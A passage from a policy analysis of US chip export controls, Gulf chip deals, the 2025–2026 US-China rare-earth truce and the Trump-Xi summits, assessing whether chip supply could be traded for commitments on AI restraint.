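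The rule therefore can't show whether a quota would have changed anyone's conduct, though it does show how quickly a supplier can withdraw an offer. A government that had started securing its data centres in January to earn more chips would have lost the reward in May without breaking any promise, much as Iran lost its sanctions relief in 2018.

### What the Gulf states paid

The Trump administration replaced the worldwide quotas with separate deals. In May 2025 the United Arab Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it built at home with American chips. That November the Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. Both had to meet security and reporting requirements, but the announced terms didn't limit the models they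 could train or require them to test those models.

Conditions on AI development would have had a better chance of working in the Gulf than almost anywhere else. The Gulf states want many chips and can't make their own, and the United States can approve the chips in batches and stop approving them after a breach. The United States used this leverage to secure investment and keep the chips away from China.

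In March 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew a draft of a new worldwide framework that would have tied large chip purchases to foreign investment. According to 3DTested, an American official said it had never got beyond an early draft. The United States has also built Pax Silica, a coalition around chip and mineral supplies, which had 24 signatories by the summer of 2026. Its founding declaration is not binding. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement at the coalition's June summit favouring a "pro-growth" approach to AI. A coalition like this could make safety a condition of supply, but so far its members have mostly promised to help each other build.

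### Chip controls against rare earths

China can also withhold goods. Manufacturers need rare earths, a group of metals, for magnets, jet engines and weapons, and only China produces some of them at scale. In April 2025, China restricted exports of several of these metals. *China's Tight Control Over Rare Earths Remains Painful Legacy of Invalidated Tariffs* describes the restrictions as retaliation for President Trump's tariffs, so the dispute did not begin with chips.

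Chips became part of the dispute that autumn. On 30 September the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by those already on its lists. On 9 October China announced its strictest controls yet, which covered foreign products containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Baskaran (2025), in *China’s New Rare Earth and Magnet Restrictions Threaten U.S. Defense Supply Chains*, pointed out that the controls gave China more leverage before Trump met President Xi Jinping.

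The two leaders met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to suspend both measures for a year (Caixin Global, 2025). The United States suspended its ownership rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The Wire China (2025) concluded that the mineral restrictions had forced the United States to delay a major expansion of its controls. The German Marshall Fund's *The Trump-Xi Summit* predicted that China would see this as proof that escalation works.

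The 2025 trade deal between the United States and China did not include AI restraint. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese commitments on rare earths, the ingredients of fentanyl, American chip companies and access to China's market. Each side gave up a restriction on the other's imports.

The episode has two implications for any future bargain over AI. If the United States cut off China's chips after a breach, China could respond by cutting off rare earths, so carrying out the American threat would hurt the United States more and the threat would be less believable. But China's ability to withhold rare earths could also make up for a weakness in the proposals for conditional access, under which the United States, as the main chip supplier, had little to lose by cheating. A deal that put both chips and rare earths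 at risk would give each country a reason to keep its word.

### Did China resume its exports?

American imports of Chinese rare earths stayed far below their previous level after the truce. The first row of the table comes from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, as reported in IANS's *Chip curbs, mineral supplies test Trump’s China diplomacy ahead of Xi talks* (2026). The second comes from Global Trade Alert, which monitors trade policy, and the third from Semafor's *Chinese magnet shipments to US fall despite trade truce* (2026).

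| Chinese shipments to the US | Compared with | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| **Rare-earth compounds and metals, November 2025 to September 2026** | Before April 2025 | 75% (19.3 tonnes a month, down from 76.8) |
| **Mixed and alloyed rare earths since the truce** | Earlier benchmark | 60% |
| **Rare-earth magnets, 2026 up to July** | 2022–2024 average | 20% |

Weak demand is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall. CSIS's *Rare Earth Export Restrictions One Year Later* reports that when China eased its controls in November 2025, magnet shipments to Europe were 60 per cent higher than a year earlier, while American imports fell by 11 per cent. Global Trade Alert found that the United States was the only major buyer still short, and suggested this might be "delayed punishment" for starting the trade war. But China didn't cut the United States off completely. Its exports of yttrium, which protects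 jet engines from heat, reached 20 tonnes in February 2026, compared with more than 66 in January 2025. *China exports to US rise of rare earth critical to aerospace sector* (Smith, 2026) reported that they rose again in July.

Whether China broke the agreement depends on whose account of it one accepts. The White House announced that China would "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls. Caixin reported that the two governments suspended only their newest restrictions, which would leave in place the licences China introduced in April 2025. After Trump and Xi met again in May 2026, Henry Sanderson of the Royal United Services Institute told S&P Global (2026) that the American summary of the meeting suggested China would keep its licensing system. China can therefore delay or refuse individual licences without openly ending the truce.

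The United States did not respond by reviving its ownership rule. Doing so would have released China from its side of the deal, and American manufacturers could have lost the supplies they were still getting. Smaller disputes didn't end the truce either. In June 2026, China added 10 American companies to its export control list and restricted government purchases from 46, according to *US-China rare earth clash 2.0* (Seth, 2026).

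The two governments formalised an extension on 9 November, as the original year ran out, and the truce now runs until 10 January 2027. Fitzgerald (2026) reported the Chinese side of the extension in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. The short extension lets each side reconsider soon, but unless both expect to renew it, each also has less to lose by cheating.

### The chips that China did not buy

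While the truce was in force, the United States offered China better chips. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 there if the government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 was more powerful than any chip Nvidia could then sell to China, though no longer Nvidia's best. In BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), issued the next month, the Commerce Department agreed to consider applications case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Exporters had to show that American customers would still have enough chips and that the buyer would not use the chips for military purposes. The ban on military use is a kind of restraint, but it applies only to particular chips and does not limit China's other AI programmes.

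The department cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or as many as 750,000 in total. But by July very few had arrived, according to an American trade official. Chinese customs officers were still blocking the chips in September, according to Stan (2026), *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "a paucity of orders" from China, which he attributed to its efforts to develop its own chips. He also thought China was probably many years behind (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

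Chinese companies have ordered few H200 chips, but they may still have a use for them, since a company has little reason to order what customs will stop. The low orders suggest that the Chinese government will accept a shortage now to avoid depending on American suppliers later. If so, threatening to withdraw the H200 licences would do little to make China keep an AI agreement.

### New limits in the week of a summit

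Chinese companies could still rent American chips in other countries, a gap in the export controls that Anthropic had complained about. The Commerce Department moved to close it with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide companies headquartered in China with more computing power than the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provide such companies with more than this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

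BIS (2026) said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. IANS, citing the New York Times, reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had favoured a softer approach. It also reported that supporters of tighter controls feared Trump might trade the new limits away in his talks with Xi. Trump doesn't appear to have done so. After the meeting, Bessent said the H200 was still the best chip China could buy.

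Rented computing power would suit a bargain over AI restraint because a supplier can withdraw it immediately. But the new requirement depends mainly on where a customer is headquartered, not on how carefully it tests its models.

Congress may also leave a future president with less to offer China. Jensen Huang, perhaps the strongest advocate in Washington of selling AI hardware to China, resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November. The Business Times' *AI chips, rare earths and trade* (2026) reports that critics of China in Congress are using his departure to promote three bills that would restrict technology exports further. If a law fixed the restrictions regardless of what China did, a president couldn't relax them in return for restraint.

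### What the summits agreed on AI

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. They discussed AI each time, but made no public agreement connecting it to chips or trade.

| Meeting | AI | Chips and trade |
|---|---|---|
| **Beijing, May** | Discussed shared safety standards but signed nothing | Did not discuss chip controls, according to the US trade representative; agreed on a Board of Trade |
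| **Washington, September** | Agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents | Board of Trade began work; no progress on critical minerals |
| **Shenzhen, November** | Agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI | Discussed trade without announcing a deal |

On 26 September the two governments announced the incident channel and faster work on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. In November the channel was still a plan. Bessent said the two countries would use it to alert each other to serious incidents involving their models, and that they also planned to compare how they evaluate advanced models before release. Both sides would benefit from such warnings, so the channel should last without a link to chips.

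Bessent gave two versions of the military agreement, one in which humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and another in which they must be involved before either country launches a major military operation. The second, narrower version would still go further than the November 2024 agreement between President Joe Biden and Xi, which covered only decisions to use nuclear weapons. But it would allow an army to let AI choose individual targets once a person had approved the operation.

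Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement, which suggests that the United States wants to keep it separate from the dispute over chips. That seems sensible because neither country would want the other's software to start a war, so both have a reason to comply. Outsiders also can't easily see whether a person or software made a decision inside a military command. If chip sales depended on such uncertain evidence, a false accusation could damage both agreements. But a government that came to believe automated decisions would win a war could adopt them secretly, and Bessent described no inspection or penalty that would stop it.

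Neither Washington nor Beijing has shown much interest in offering the other anything in return for stricter limits. Beijing dismissed the AI industry's proposal for a slowdown as fearmongering, according to Stan. Bessent argued that keeping American laboratories in the lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A chip supplier can reward restraint only if it wants that restraint enough to give up some of its advantage, which the United States has so far preferred not to do.

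Trump and Xi are next due to meet at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December. Trump has said that Xi will attend, as Interfax's *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде* (2026) reported on 5 December. The two leaders will probably have to decide there whether to extend the truce again. If they let it lapse in January and still open the incident channel, that would be better evidence that they can keep AI safety apart from trade than any official's assurance.
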